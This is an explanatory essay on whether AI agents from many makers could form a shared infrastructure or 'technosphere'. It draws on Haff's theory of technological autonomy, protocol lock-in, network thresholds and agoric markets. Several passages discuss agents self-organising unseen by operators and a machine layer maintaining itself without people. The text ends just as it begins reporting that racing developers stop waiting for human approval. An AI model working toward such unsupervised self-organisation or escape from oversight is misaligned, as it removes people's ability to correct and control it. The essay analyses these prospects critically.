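# Could many AI systems grow into a shared technosphere, and what place would people have in it?

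## What is meant by a technosphere of machine intelligences?

The technosphere is the worldwide system of interlinked technologies and institutions, with people among its parts. The American geologist Peter Haff gave the word this meaning in the 2010s, and it covers far more than computers. A technosphere of machine intelligences would be a newer part of that system, in which AI systems from many makers came to depend on the same computers, ways of sending messages, proofs of identity and means of payment. This common layer could form without anyone planning it, as each firm connected its own systems to whatever other firms' systems already used.

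The worry is that AI systems might increasingly do business with one another through this layer, while most people have no say in how it works or cannot use it at all. That description could fit a network of shopping assistants or a machine economy that repairs its own power stations. Evidence for the first is not evidence for the second, so which evidence is relevant depends on the definition.

### From noosphere to technosphere

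The idea of a thinking layer around the Earth is older than the electronic computer. In *The Biosphere and the Noosphere*, the Russian geochemist Vladimir Vernadsky (1945) called it the "noosphere", from the Greek for mind. He credited the word to lectures that the French philosopher Édouard Le Roy gave in Paris in 1927, and Le Roy said he had developed the idea with his friend Pierre Teilhard de Chardin. Vernadsky's noosphere is a stage in the history of the biosphere, the zone of life, in which human thought and work become a geological force. His evidence was largely chemical. He noted that people were producing billions of tons of iron, as well as metallic aluminium, which by his account had never existed on the planet before. He wrote that humanity was approaching this new state "without our noticing it", but he ended by saying that the future is in our hands. His version therefore included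 both unplanned growth and human control, which later writers treated separately.

Teilhard de Chardin, a Jesuit and palaeontologist, gave machines a larger part in *The Formation of the Noosphere*, written in 1947. He held that every machine now came into being as a function of the others, and that together they were forming one network around the Earth. He counted radio, television and the first electronic computers among the organs of a collective brain. He conceded that no single centre of superhuman consciousness had appeared, but he thought that linked human minds could already do what no one mind could do alone. Mass unemployment did not alarm him, because he expected research to absorb the energies that machines set free.

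The science writer Wil Lepkowski was apparently the first to use the word "technosphere". He wrote in the journal *Science* in 1960 that "modern man has become a goalless, lonely prisoner of his technosphere", a line quoted in Environmental History Now's *Rethinking Incomplete Metaphors for the Earth System* (2026). The Canadian control engineer John Milsum brought the word into systems theory in 1968. According to the University of Vienna's *Technosphere*, a short encyclopaedic entry, he treated the technosphere as distinct from the social sphere that human beings form. The biologist Julian Huxley used the word in 1969 in a reflection on the first Moon landing.

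Haff includes people in the technosphere, which he defines as the interlinked network of the world's humans and technological artefacts, a definition restated in *Technosphere* (Haff, 2023). His list of its contents includes transistors, mobile phones, farm soils, legal treatises, political parties, armies, nation states and most living people. In a conversation with Hörl, he added the bottles of water on the table. Haff argues that nobody designed this system. In his account, it grew with only piecemeal planning, through feedback processes that most of the people inside it did not know about. He calls it autonomous because it now runs largely beyond human control. He also argues that it has a purpose, its own survival, and that such a purpose does not require consciousness or intention. *Humans and technology in the Anthropocene* (Haff, 2014) had earlier summarised the system's dynamics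 in six rules.

Some definitions exclude people. *Delineating the technosphere* (Galbraith, Al Faisal and colleagues, 2025) defines the technosphere as all non-food matter that has left the Earth's other spheres and taken on new states that can provide end uses to humans. This excludes living things, which stay in the biosphere, and corporations, institutions and social norms, which are not matter. What remains weighs about a trillion tonnes, roughly half of it buildings and a third transport infrastructure, and has doubled about every 20 years since 1900. Galbraith and colleagues chose the narrower boundary partly for bookkeeping and partly for the philosophical reason that it keeps human agency separate from the machinery, a distinction that Haff's account could blur.

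The disagreement matters because either definition, taken alone, settles the question of people's place without any evidence about the world. Haff's definition always includes people, even those who have no influence over the technosphere and get no comfort from it, while the definition from Galbraith and colleagues always excludes them. The second definition also implies, though Galbraith and colleagues do not say so, that a set of machines that kept itself going but was no longer of any use to humans would stop counting as technosphere.

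Haff's usage suits the present subject better because it includes owners, firms and governments as well as hardware, but it should not be treated as evidence. Environmental History Now warns that noosphere and technosphere are both incomplete metaphors, which conspiracy theorists have found easy to fill in, and asks readers to keep such metaphors separate from scientific theory. That warning is fair, so anyone making a claim about AI systems has to say what the systems would be doing if it were true.

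### Agents and protocols

An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a task over many steps by using tools, software and messages, with little human direction between steps. At its centre is a model, usually a large language model: a program, trained on a great deal of text, that takes in text and returns text. A model by itself cannot book a train or move money. Ordinary software around it makes that possible, and it works in a loop:

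1. The software sends the model the task, a list of available tools and a record of everything done so far.
2. The model returns either a final answer or a request, in a fixed format, to use one of the tools. A tool may be a search engine, a database or a program that sends payments.
3. The software runs the tool, adds the result to the record and calls the model again.

A message from another agent also enters the loop as more text in the record. Agents and models are therefore different things, and their numbers need not match. *AI Compute Architecture and Evolution Trends* (2025) points out that developers can configure one model into several distinct agents.

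Two agents from the same maker can exchange messages in any form that maker chooses, but agents from different makers need a protocol, a published set of rules for exchanging messages. *A Survey of AI Agent Protocols* (2025) describes such protocols as fixing the rules, formats and procedures for communication among agents, and between agents and outside systems. Neither side then has to know how the other works inside.

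Suppose a café owner asks her agent to restock paper filters for less than 80 euros. A wholesaler sells filters through an agent that a different company built. The café's agent finds a machine-readable description of the wholesaler's agent in a directory. The two agents exchange credentials, which give each some proof of whom the other acts for. The café's agent requests 2,000 filters by Friday. The wholesaler's agent quotes 86 euros, or 74 for delivery on Monday. Since 86 is over the limit, the café's agent can either accept the later date or refer the matter to the owner. It chooses Monday, a payment service transfers 74 euros, and over the weekend the café's agent receives a message that the parcel has left the warehouse.

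Most of the steps before the payment have counterparts in existing rules. *Beyond Message Passing* (2026) describes a Google protocol that covers how agents discover each other, negotiate permissions, exchange structured messages and track long-running tasks. The survey also separates three levels at which an exchange can fail. In the café's case, the message may not arrive, it may arrive in a format the other agent cannot parse, or it may parse correctly while "one box" means 100 filters to the buyer and 1,000 to the seller. A published format helps a lot with the first two problems but only a little with the third.

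### The shared layer and three grades of the claim

Neither company in the example built everything the sale required. Both relied on a directory, a way of proving identity, a message format, a payment service, and data centres to run the models. Together these make up the shared layer, the common services (computing, communication, identity, payment) on which AI systems from different makers depend. This layer is smaller than both Haff's technosphere and the "AI-based ecosystem" of *AI Compute Architecture and Evolution Trends*, which includes users, robots, logistics and physical facilities. The café, the warehouse and the van depend on the layer but are not part of it.

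Claims about the shared layer come in three grades, according to how much they leave for people to do.

**Common use** is the modest grade of technosphere, in which agents from many makers rely on the same services, which people build and run. If one identity or payment service went down for an afternoon, and agents from a dozen unrelated makers could not finish their tasks until its engineers restored it, that would show common use, at least for that service. A count of the firms that endorse a protocol would not show it, since endorsing one takes little effort.

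**Self-organisation** means that agents build or change part of the shared layer themselves, without a human plan for it. An agent that writes a payment program because its employer asked for one does not qualify, however good the program is. A channel, rule or service is a sign of self-organisation if many agents rely on it, no person designed or requested it, and the operators discover it only afterwards. It should also outlast the agents that began it, because other agents cannot build on a workaround that disappears at the end of a task.

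**Self-maintenance** means that the shared layer keeps itself supplied and repaired without human work. This covers electricity, chips, cooling and spare parts as well as software. To demonstrate it, machines would have to keep the layer running for longer than its parts last. They would have to make, deliver and install replacements for worn-out processors and burnt-out transformers, and supply the energy for all of this, with no person working anywhere along the chain. A data centre that runs overnight with nobody in the building is not evidence of self-maintenance, because it still depends on technicians who return in the morning.

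The grades need not follow one another as stages. A thousand agents from a single maker could organise themselves without any layer shared with other makers. Engineers could, in principle, design every part of a self-repairing system, which would then maintain itself without ever having organised itself. And common use could last indefinitely with people in charge of every part, as it has with the telephone network.

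### Outsiders, access and influence

An outsider is a person or organization that neither owns nor operates any part of the shared layer. The café owner and the wholesaler are outsiders, as are most governments, most firms and nearly everybody alive. Outsiders are still inside Haff's technosphere, so the narrower term is useful because it describes a position that people can be in and can leave.

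Being an outsider is not necessarily bad. Most people own no part of the electricity grid and live well by it. An outsider's position depends on access, which is the ability to use the shared layer, and influence, which is the ability to change it. A household with a socket has access to the grid but cannot alter the voltage. The café owner has access through her agent, which is her delegate, meaning that it acts in the shared layer on her behalf. She has no influence over the message format, the payment service's fees or the conditions for a directory listing. A regulator may have influence without access, with the power to forbid a fee but no agent of its own.

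People can lose access without anybody deciding to shut them out. The *Agent Network Protocol Technical White Paper* (2025) argues that the existing internet suits human visitors, so an AI system has to imitate a person who clicks and browses. It proposes a network of data and services that agents can read and call directly. If much commerce moved to such a network, a person with an ordinary browser might find little there to read and would need an agent for errands that she used to run herself. She would have access only as long as somebody supplied her with an agent and the other agents accepted it.

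### How it differs from a superintelligence and from the older internet

A shared layer of AI agents has many owners and no obvious edge, and the agents in it could all be rather ordinary. People would depend on it because a firm that disconnected its agents would lose its suppliers and customers, whose agents were still connected. Much writing about advanced AI instead imagines a single system that outperforms people at nearly everything. That system would have a maker and a boundary, and presumably somebody could switch it off at the start. The two can overlap, since a very capable system could use the shared layer like any other, and under the patchwork AGI hypothesis, general capability appears first in a network of narrower agents. The agents in such a network may also be less varied than they look. If agents from fifty firms all call the same model, a fault in that model can reach all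 fifty firms at once.

The contrast with the older internet is less sharp. Long before there were agents, programs exchanged messages and computers settled card payments with no person watching. But programmers had decided in advance what each program could send and what would happen next. An agent chooses its tools and writes its messages as it works, including in situations its maker never specified. Two agents can therefore reach an agreement that no programmer wrote, and if it goes wrong, it may be hard to say whose agreement it was.

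*Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan et al., 2025) starts from that difficulty. It proposes "agent infrastructure", meaning technical systems and shared protocols, external to the agents, that mediate how agents deal with one another and with the world. This infrastructure would attribute actions to particular agents, their users or other parties; shape interactions among agents; and detect and remedy harmful actions. Chan and colleagues expect it to become as indispensable to agents as HTTPS, the protocol that secures the connection between a browser and a website, is to the internet. HTTPS can confirm that the café owner has reached the wholesaler's site and not an impostor's, but it can't show that the agent placing an order has her permission to spend 74 euros. People would design agent infrastructure on purpose, so it belongs with common use.

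## Can a technological system follow its own dynamics, with people as its parts?

Haff holds that the technosphere includes people among its parts but follows its own dynamics, which come from how those parts interact. In a traffic jam, for example, every driver picks a speed and wants to get home, but together they produce a standstill that none of them chose. Haff applies this idea to all technology and adds the stronger claim that people cannot take control of the result.

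### A new sphere of the Earth

Geologists divide the Earth into spheres of rock, water, air and living matter, and Haff counts technology as a fifth. Mendes (2021), in *Does the Sustainability of the Anthropocene Technosphere Imply an Existential Risk*, describes how Haff compares technology with the four older spheres on five criteria: whether it spans the globe, whether it takes its materials and energy from the existing spheres, whether it leaves those spheres working, whether it recycles, and whether it is autonomous.

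Technology easily meets the first criterion, global extent. Communication and transport reach nearly everywhere, and Haff gives the example of the modern state, which he treats as a technology of political organisation and in which almost everyone now lives. On the second criterion, technology takes water, oxygen, organic material and information from the older spheres. Haff regards domestic animals as new technological parts built to an old design, their DNA, which came from the biosphere. He says the older spheres still work as global systems, "at least for the time being".

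Autonomy looks less plausible, since a power station, unlike the atmosphere, needs people to run it. On Mendes's reading, however, the autonomy belongs to the whole system and not to its parts. Operators control each power station, but nobody operates all the power stations, roads, banks and ministries together. Mendes notes that a system with this kind of autonomy still needs human labour, so Haff's theory is no evidence for self-maintenance, the third grade of the claim about AI systems.

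Technology recycles poorly, so Haff treats its place among the Earth's spheres as provisional. Almost no matter enters or leaves the Earth, so a sphere that doesn't recycle will sooner or later run short of supplies or be overwhelmed by its waste. *The Grass of the Universe* (2024) follows Haff in comparing the present with the Great Oxidation Event of about 2.5 billion years ago, when oxygen, the waste gas of photosynthesising bacteria, built up in the air. Life eventually turned that waste into a resource. This precedent offers people little reassurance, because the organisms that breathe oxygen had a very long time to evolve, while carbon dioxide from fossil fuels is building up within a few human lifetimes.

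Haff also argued, in *Technology as a geological phenomenon*, that the seven billion people then alive could not exist without large-scale technology, and that if it vanished the population would fall towards ten million, roughly what it was in the Stone Age. The figure is for the loss of all large-scale technology at once, farming included, so we can infer little from it about partial failures. It also doesn't show whether people control technology, since a patient may depend completely on a ventilator that hospital staff control.

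### The six rules

The argument about control rests on differences of scale. Renn's *Metamorphosis of the technosphere* traces Haff's method to statistical physics, where a "coarse-grained" description keeps the collective behaviour of a system and drops the detail. A coarse-grained description of a motorway records the density of traffic and ignores individual cars. Haff describes technology in the same way and asks which things can act on which others, given their sizes. He summarised the answers in six rules, which he offered as physical necessities, not metaphors.

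Under the rule of **inaccessibility**, large components of the technosphere cannot directly influence the behaviour of their human parts. A national railway covers thousands of kilometres, and it can turn a passenger back only through something of about her own size, such as a guard, a locked gate or a notice that her train isn't running. If a guard stops her, she will probably blame the guard. Mendes takes the rule as a reminder that people attend to near causes and overlook the larger system behind them.

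**Impotence.** Most people cannot significantly influence the behaviour of large technological systems. If one household switches off its heating in protest, the drop in demand is lost in the grid's normal fluctuations. Likewise, governments seldom change a policy because one person complained. Haff allows for exceptions, such as sabotage. A few people who damage the right part of a power grid can black out a large area, but they can't make the grid run on a different fuel.

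A person cannot control a technological system that has more behaviours than they do. Haff draws here on the British cyberneticist W. Ross Ashby. If a machine can go wrong in 1,000 ways and each fault needs its own remedy, an operator who knows 20 remedies can correct at most 20 of the faults. A crew can control a warship because its designers matched its operation to what a crew can handle. Nobody designed the technosphere, which Haff says is not "a giant version of a navy ship".

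This rule is weaker than it looks, because the number of behaviours that matter depends on what one wants to control. A driver doesn't control each ignition in the engine, but she can still stop at a red light. Haff notes that the technosphere has kept going for years, worldwide, without anyone understanding how, and infers that it has more behaviours than its supposed controllers could regulate. That is a good reason to doubt that anybody runs the whole technosphere, but a much weaker reason to doubt that a government could limit one pollutant.

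Under Haff's rule of reciprocity, people can interact directly only with systems of their own size. Haff's examples of such systems are a mobile phone and a car, while a microchip is too small and the whole technosphere is too large. A finger is far too big to set a single transistor, so the phone has a screen that turns a touch into millions of tiny electrical changes. Similarly, a ballot paper connects a person to a larger system by turning a pencil mark into a very small part of a change of government. According to Haff, people who forget this rule come to believe that they created large-scale technology and control it, because the parts they handle respond as they intend.

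**Performance.** Most parts of a system must spend at least some of their effort supporting it. An engineer does this by repairing a substation, and a customer does it just by paying her bill. Technosphere Magazine's *Taking on the Technosphere*, one side of a debate about Haff, also includes people who top up the oil in their cars or fix their home routers, and concludes that we work for infrastructure as much as it works for us. Haff writes that, from the technosphere's perspective, people who can't contribute, such as the sick and the homeless, are "broken parts", which the system in effect discards unless it can make them serviceable again.

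Under the rule of **provision**, a system must give its parts the surroundings they need to do their work. The substation engineer needs food, a road to the substation and a doctor when she falls ill. Haff writes that the technosphere must provide for "most humans", but only well enough for them to survive and function, which is less than a good life. He later broadened the rule to cover compulsion and incentives as well as support. The last two rules reinforce each other: people get services they want, they work and pay for more of them, and the system grows. The rule of provision depends on the system's need for human work, so it gives no assurance that people would be provided for if that need ended.

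### What size of body can change a large system?

The rules are about mismatches of size, and they imply that a body comparable in size to the system can do what a single person cannot. A state can license an electricity company, fine it, break it up or buy it. The company can respond by threatening to close its plants. Both have enough staff, money and lawyers to keep up with each other's moves, which is roughly what the rule of control requires. Someone who wants a different grid will therefore get further by working through a ministry, a union or a large customer than by changing her own electricity use.

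Haff's list of the technosphere's parts includes states, so the rule of performance applies to them too. A government that let the power fail for a month would probably fall. States can steer a sector within such limits, but nothing exists on the scale of the whole technosphere to deal with it. The state is also a large system relative to a citizen, so the rule of impotence applies to her dealings with it.

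Haff ends by recommending compromise rather than control. In his view, improving human welfare and defending against pandemics or asteroids require ever more energy, but no system can increase its energy use for ever, and the side-effects may eventually come faster than people can adapt. He suggests that in the short run people might support rising consumption in exchange for the technosphere's "acquiescence" in sending the energy where it does some good, such as medicine or removing carbon from the air. But people would have to strike any such bargain with ministers, investors and the heads of energy companies, whom the coarse-grained description leaves out.

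### Does "autonomy" hide the people who decide?

Many of Haff's critics start from that omission. Pieper (2024), in *Technology as a Strategy of the Human?*, asks whether globalised technology, with AI among his examples, is a strategy of humanity towards nature or of some humans over others. If it is a strategy of some humans over others, a theory about "most humans" will miss what matters. If forty people decided how the world's power stations ran, the rule of impotence would still be true of everybody else. It would look like a law of physics, but it would be a result of who owned the power stations.

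The repair of a power grid can be described as the system's own behavior or as the result of people's decisions. When part of a grid fails, Technosphere Magazine observes, a swarm of human and automatic activity restores it, and the grid repairs itself "as if it were autonomous". One could equally say that a utility sent out repair crews, on a budget its directors had approved, to the districts its managers had put first. Both accounts are true, but only the second gives a resident who waited nine days for her electricity any idea whom to complain to.

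Haff would probably reply that the directors are parts too, since they must keep the power on and satisfy lenders, and if they refuse, others will replace them and do much the same. Renn, though a critic, accepts much of this. He agrees that the technosphere organises itself and that its structures tend to persist while the people in them come and go. But the reply works only where the replacement would have made the same decision. That is often the case, but sometimes it clearly isn't, as when one government builds nuclear power stations and its neighbour closes them. Coarse-graining can't settle the matter, because a description that leaves out individual decisions can't be evidence that they make no difference. The method works for a gas because the molecules are much alike, but people's influence over technology is far less evenly spread.

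Renn's deeper objection is to handing human agency to some larger power, as people have done with Fate or Mother Earth, and then relying on it. He prefers the word "ergosphere", from the Greek for work, for a sphere that human labour has made and that politics can still reshape. *Does the technosphere exist?* (2025) takes the opposite side more confidently than Haff, calling the impression of human control "a pre-scientific delusion". *Seminar Technosphere / Co-Evolution*, from the Berlin arts centre Haus der Kulturen der Welt (HKW), describes a view between the two, in which thought controls what individuals do, but institutions, which store knowledge but cannot think, control what they do together. This view seems the most useful of the three because it explains how a system can drift where none of its members wanted it to go, and it leaves open the possibility that better institutions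 would drift less.

The clearest counter-evidence is that organised groups have changed large systems. When chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases then common in refrigerators and spray cans, turned out to be destroying the ozone layer, governments agreed to phase them out, and industry complied. Haff could answer that this barely disrupted the technosphere, because factories switched to other chemicals and went on making refrigerators. As Mendes quotes him, policies that consider only human welfare and ignore technology's need to go on consuming energy at a high rate "are likely to fail or be slow to implement". This is one of the few testable predictions the theory makes. If the theory is right, treaties that swap one substance for another should succeed far more often than treaties that reduce total energy use. The ozone agreement fits that prediction, so it refutes the idea that nobody can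 change large systems but not Haff's narrower claim. That claim is still hard to test, because "slow to implement" would describe nearly every policy that ever worked.

A sceptic might also say that the six rules fit any large institution. Most monks could not influence their medieval monastic order, which required work from them and fed and housed them so that they could do it. Haff would agree, since he presents his rules as applying to all dynamical systems. But then the rules cannot show that technology is a special case. The technosphere differs from the monastery because a monk could leave, whereas all but a few hermits and hunter-gatherers now live inside the technosphere.

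Donges and colleagues made a different criticism in 2017. In a passage that Mendes quotes, they found Haff's perspective incompatible with the humanistic view behind the sustainability debate. They also objected to his fixed layers of scale and proposed a co-evolutionary account instead, in which societies, technologies and the natural Earth form a network and keep changing one another. On that account, a law can alter a technology, the technology can alter what voters want, and the voters can alter the next law, so it makes little sense to ask which of them is in charge. Haff replied that attention to physical necessity shows us which humanitarian goals are achievable. This answers the humanistic objection but not the point about co-evolution, which Haff partly concedes when he writes that the technosphere responds to the actions of its human parts as well as affecting them.

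Haff's own view of prediction weakens the case for pessimism. *Technosphere Now* (Haff, 2018) argues that neither the technosphere nor the biosphere can have laws like Newton's that predict how it will develop. Physicists can compute a planet's path because they know in advance every state it might occupy. Nobody can list in advance the inventions and institutions that may yet exist, so beyond the short term the technosphere is unpredictable "even statistically". Haff treats his rules as limits that any future technosphere must stay within. But if we can't list future institutions, we can't rule out one with enough staff and knowledge to regulate far more than any present government does.

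### Immature and mature technospheres

*Intelligence as a planetary scale process*, a paper by the astrobiologists Frank, Grinspoon and Walker (2022), describes what such regulation might look like. They define planetary intelligence as collective knowledge that operates at the scale of a planet and is part of how the planet's systems work. A planet may reach it in four stages. In an immature biosphere, life is too sparse to affect the air and oceans much. In a mature biosphere, which Earth reached at about the time of the Great Oxidation Event, life and the planet regulate each other. An immature technosphere changes the planet strongly but by accident. A mature technosphere would change the planet on purpose, in ways that sustained both itself and the biosphere.

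They place the present Earth in the third stage. What it lacks is autopoiesis, a term from biology for a system that continually produces the conditions of its own existence, as a living cell does. Industrial civilisation is wearing down the stable climate on which it depends, so by this measure it ranks below the mature biosphere that came before it. Frank and colleagues express the problem with a ratio from a model by Savitch and others:

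γ = (S × P × N) / (B × ΔT)

Here S is how strongly the climate warms when carbon dioxide doubles, P is the carbon dioxide each person produces, N is the largest population the planet can carry, B is the birth rate without help from technology, and ΔT is the range of temperature change the civilisation can tolerate. When the ratio γ is above 1, people push the climate out of the tolerable range within a few generations, and the population falls quickly. In one run, starting from 1850 conditions, the crisis begins around the year 2800 and halves the population within three centuries. These dates are not a forecast. The ratio is useful because it shows that γ would fall with lower emissions per person, a smaller population, or a civilisation that tolerates more warming.

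A technosphere can mature without anyone controlling the whole. Frank and colleagues expect order to come from many local interactions, as it does in an ecosystem. They remark that a benevolent dictator would arguably not count as planetary intelligence, because control would be centralized. Haff's rule of control does not apply here, because it limits only what a controller can do. Frank and colleagues' best example is the CFC agreement, which they call only "nascent" because individuals and governments still made the decisions. Their other examples, a defence against asteroids and a response to global warming, remain unfinished.

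Frank and colleagues discuss AI only briefly. They suggest that it might mediate the loop by which knowledge of humanity's effects on the planet changes what humanity does. They also mention AI with human assistance as a case of "human computation", in which people serve as computing elements inside a larger system. This second idea is quite close to Haff's view of people as parts. A mature technosphere would not necessarily improve people's position, since Frank and colleagues warn that what sustains a collective may differ from what its members prefer. Walker goes further in OpenMind's *Planetary Intelligence*, writing that intelligent individuals "may be a passing evolutionary phase" on the way to a collective intelligence.

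Inference's *Planetary Intelligence*, a critical response, groups the paper with stories that give humanity the leading role, in this case as the brain of the biosphere. Haff would presumably share that suspicion, but his sharpest disagreement with the three astrobiologists is about energy. They picture a mature technosphere in a long-lasting steady state with the rest of the planet. Haff denies that a steady state would offer any safety, because a precarious civilisation in an unpredictable world has to keep innovating, and innovation takes more and more energy. Neither view has been tested, since Earth is the only known planet with a technosphere. Its energy use has kept rising so far.

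## Why would separately built AI systems end up on common infrastructure?

Haff explains how technology as a whole can grow without a plan, but he gives no specific reason why rival AI companies would connect their systems. Each company could keep its agents to itself and lose only the business those agents might have done with other companies' agents. Whether that business is enough to bring all the companies onto shared infrastructure depends on how much it costs to connect and what the others have already chosen.

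### What a common standard saves

Suppose 200 companies each run a system with its own message format, and each wants to deal with all the others. Without a common format, every pair of companies needs a translator, a program that converts messages in both directions. The first company needs 199 of them. The second needs another 198, since it already shares one with the first, and so on down the list. For n systems the total is

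n(n − 1)/2

which comes to 19,900 when n is 200. If the companies agree on a standard, each needs only one adapter, a program that converts between its own format and the standard, and the total falls to 200. The difference grows with each newcomer, because company number 201 would have to add either 200 translators or one adapter.

The saving depends on how many partners each company wants. If each of the 200 deals with just two others, they need 200 translators in total, the same as the number of adapters, so agreeing on a standard would be wasted effort. With 20 partners each, they need 2,000. A standard therefore saves the most work where companies have many partners or keep changing them.

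A common format also saves the most money where translation is expensive, and AI may be making translation cheap. *LLM Agents Are the Antidote to Walled Gardens* (Marro and Torr, 2025) argues that agents built on language models can work out that one company's "arrival date" is another's "deliver by", write the code that converts between them, and reuse it. The paper calls the result universal interoperability, meaning that any two digital services could exchange data through adapters that AI supplies. If a program costs 5,000 euros to write, 200 companies would pay 99.5 million euros for a translator between every pair, or 1 million for one program each to connect to a common format. At 5 euros a program, the totals fall to 99,500 and 1,000 euros, and a company that likes its own format might well keep it. Good translators thus make it easier for systems to connect, but give the companies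 that build those systems less reason to adopt a common format.

If most of the 19,900 translators ran on models from three suppliers, the companies could still depend on the same infrastructure without agreeing on anything. Marro and Torr themselves warn of new lock-in around particular agent frameworks. Translation also has limits, since a program can rewrite a credential in another format but can't make the other side trust whoever issued it.

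### How one standard wins

The adapter count explains why companies might want a standard, but not which one they would get. In *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* (1989), the economist Brian Arthur studied that problem with a simple model of lock-in, where a standard keeps winning new users because others already use it, even if a rival would be better. In the model, technologies improve as more people adopt them. Adopters arrive one at a time in an unpredictable order, and each permanently chooses the technology that is worth most to them at that moment.

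Suppose equal numbers of retailers and banks are choosing between standards A and B for their agents. So far, N(A) companies have chosen A and N(B) have chosen B.

| Company | Value of A | Value of B |
|---|---|---|
| Retailer | 10 + N(A) | 8 + N(B) |
| Bank | 8 + N(A) | 10 + N(B) |

At first, retailers choose A and banks choose B. But once A is more than two users ahead, banks get more from A as well. Say the first five arrivals are two retailers, a bank and two more retailers. (The two standards are worth the same to the bank when it arrives, so we assume it chooses B.) A now has four users and B has one. The next bank would get 8 + 4 = 12 from A and 10 + 1 = 11 from B, so it chooses A. That increases A's lead, so every later company chooses A too.

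Until that point, each arrival is equally likely to raise or lower A's lead by one. On average it takes nine arrivals for one standard to get three ahead, and each standard is equally likely to win. If retailers preferred A more strongly, valuing B at only 4 + N(B), they would keep choosing A until B was more than 6 ahead, and A would win 70% of the time.

Companies can all end up on the worse standard without any of them making a mistake. Suppose each new user adds 2 to the value of B but only 1 to the value of A. If the first three arrivals happen to be retailers, and they join A, the next bank gets 11 from A and 10 from B, so it joins A too, as does every company after it. Once 100 companies have joined A, the next bank gets 108, but it would have got 210 if those companies had joined B instead.

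Lock-in is also hard to undo. In the original example, when A is 50 users ahead, a government would have to pay a bank more than 48, and a retailer more than 52, to choose B. Arthur (1983), in *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events*, an earlier version of the work, adds that a large subsidy may just shift the whole market to B. A public body that wants to influence a standard should therefore act early, when it will know least about which standard is better.

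Arthur's purest historical case is the clock face. Some early clocks, including one made for Florence cathedral in 1433, had hands that ran anticlockwise, but that convention died out after about 1550. Railways were also pushed toward a common standard, for a more practical reason. *Path Dependence*, an encyclopedia entry on economic history, explains that a track gauge is worth more to a railway when more of the lines it connects with use it.

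Lock-in happens only if the benefit from other users grows larger than the differences in what people want. If other users could add at most 1 to the value of a standard, they could not outweigh a preference worth 2, so retailers would stay with A and banks with B. In Arthur's example, two kinds of cotton-spinning machine shared the market until the 1920s because mills had access to different grades of cotton and each machine suited some mills better.

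Two of the model's assumptions fit AI agents poorly. The first is that choosing one technology rules out the other. A railway can't cheaply lay every track twice, but an agent can often support two protocols by adding a second adapter. The second is that nobody owns the competing technologies. A protocol can have an owner, who can give it away early to build a lead. Technology companies have known this for decades. *W. Brian Arthur*, the economist's own web page, quotes Eric Schmidt, then chief technology officer of Sun Microsystems, saying that Sun launched the programming language Java "based on Arthur's ideas".

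Expectations can strengthen lock-in further, because a company will prefer the standard it expects others to choose. Even an endorsement that costs a company nothing may help a protocol become the standard if other companies believe it.

### Connection by accident

A large network can also form without any company choosing a common platform. In 1960 the mathematicians Paul Erdős and Alfréd Rényi showed that this happens abruptly when links appear at random.

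Take a large number of agents and add links between random pairs. Let c be the average number of links per agent, and S the share of all agents in the largest connected group. An agent is outside that group only if none of its links leads to a member. On average it has c × S links to members, and since the links are random, the chance of it having none is exp(−cS), where exp is the exponential function. That chance must equal 1 − S, the share of agents outside the group, so

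S = 1 − exp(−cS)

With an average of 0.5 links per agent, the largest connected group is a negligible share of the whole, but with 1.5 links it includes about 58% of agents. The change begins at an average of one link. Among a million agents, raising the average from 0.9 to 1.1 takes 100,000 extra links, none of which would look important to the person who added it, and the largest group grows from a few thousand agents at most to about 176,000.

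Real networks are not random, so the formula can be badly wrong about them. Suppose 1,000 agents are divided equally among 100 companies, and each agent is linked only to its nine colleagues. By the formula, practically every agent should be in one group, but the largest group has ten members. Larger groups can form only through links between companies. A hub, by contrast, can connect many agents with few links. A directory linked to each of the 1,000 agents joins them all in one group with only 1,000 links, but if it closes, every agent that relied on it is isolated.

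A connected group may also share very little. If the café's agent can reach the wholesaler's, and the wholesaler's can reach a bank's, the café's messages reach the bank only if the wholesaler's agent forwards them, which its owner may forbid. The threshold gives good reason to expect that agents could come within reach of one another quite suddenly, before anyone has thought about the consequences, but little reason to expect them to depend on the same services. For that, they would need to gain something from the connection.

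### Specialisation and trade

Trade could provide that gain. In *Markets and Computation* (1988), the computer scientist Mark Miller and the engineer Eric Drexler proposed running large software systems as markets, which they called "agoric" after the agora, the Greek marketplace. Programs buy processor time and storage from whoever owns the machines. They pass the cost on to the programs they serve and may add a royalty for their own authors. The final user pays for all of it, but if she owns the machines, the charges for using them come back to her.

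Prices let programs share resources such as memory without a central plan. Miller and Drexler say that a program should keep a result that others may request again if storing it costs less than recalculating it for every expected request. If storage costs 2 cents an hour, a recalculation costs 1 cent and five requests arrive each hour, keeping the result saves 3 cents an hour. If demand from other programs then raises the rent to 6 cents, the program should delete the result to free the space, and it can make that decision without information about how the others will use the memory.

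Programs wouldn't trade for everything, because trade has costs such as advertising, negotiating, keeping accounts and finding out whom to trust. A trade that saves one cent isn't worth making if negotiating it costs two. The economist Ronald Coase used such costs in 1937 to explain why firms exist, and Miller and Drexler apply his explanation to software. They expected "islands of central direction in a sea of trade", where a company's agents would do small jobs for one another and go outside for large or unusual ones. The islands should shrink as negotiation between agents gets cheaper.

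Even a market like this needs some common infrastructure. Miller and Drexler describe a Xerox network in which two machines compared the protocol versions each supported, then used the latest one they shared or broke off if they shared none. Payment was harder because Miller and Drexler knew of no secure way for machines that distrusted each other to exchange money over a network without a bank that both trusted. But they expected many local currencies with exchange rates between them, so their market would need common rules for exchange, not a single payment service.

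They also argued that nobody had built such a market by 1988 because programmers could still manage without one, and because the overheads outweigh the benefits in small systems. Their proposal is therefore more relevant to thousands of agents with different owners than it was to most software of the time, but it is still an argument by analogy with human economies.

Drexler (2019) later extended the idea to AI in *Reframing Superintelligence*, which argues that general intelligence could take the form of "comprehensive AI services", a large collection of systems that each do a limited range of tasks, including building new services. He pictures the services as tiles on a floor that represents all possible tasks. A request goes to the nearest tile, and if it falls into a gap, a service-building service makes a new tile. Software finds the nearest tile by describing tasks and services as long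 lists of numbers, with similar lists for similar things. The Chinese online retailer Alibaba was already using this method to match billions of products and customers, so the number of services shouldn't be an obstacle. This picture is close to the patchwork AGI hypothesis.

Drexler's case for specialised services has weakened since 2019. He thought it would be surprising if any single kind of network were the best at playing the board game Go, recognising faces and translating English into French. One large language model can now translate, write programs and describe pictures, which leaves fewer tasks that need a specialist. Lower costs may still keep specialised models in use. *AI Compute Architecture and Evolution Trends* describes small models for particular fields as much cheaper to run and as building blocks for agents. Even then, one company could own all of them, and Drexler accepts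 that automated AI research is compatible with strong centralisation.

The AI researcher David Krueger arrives at a world of many AIs by a different route, starting from competition between developers:

1. A developer who is racing as fast as possible stops waiting for people to approve decisions, because approval takes time.
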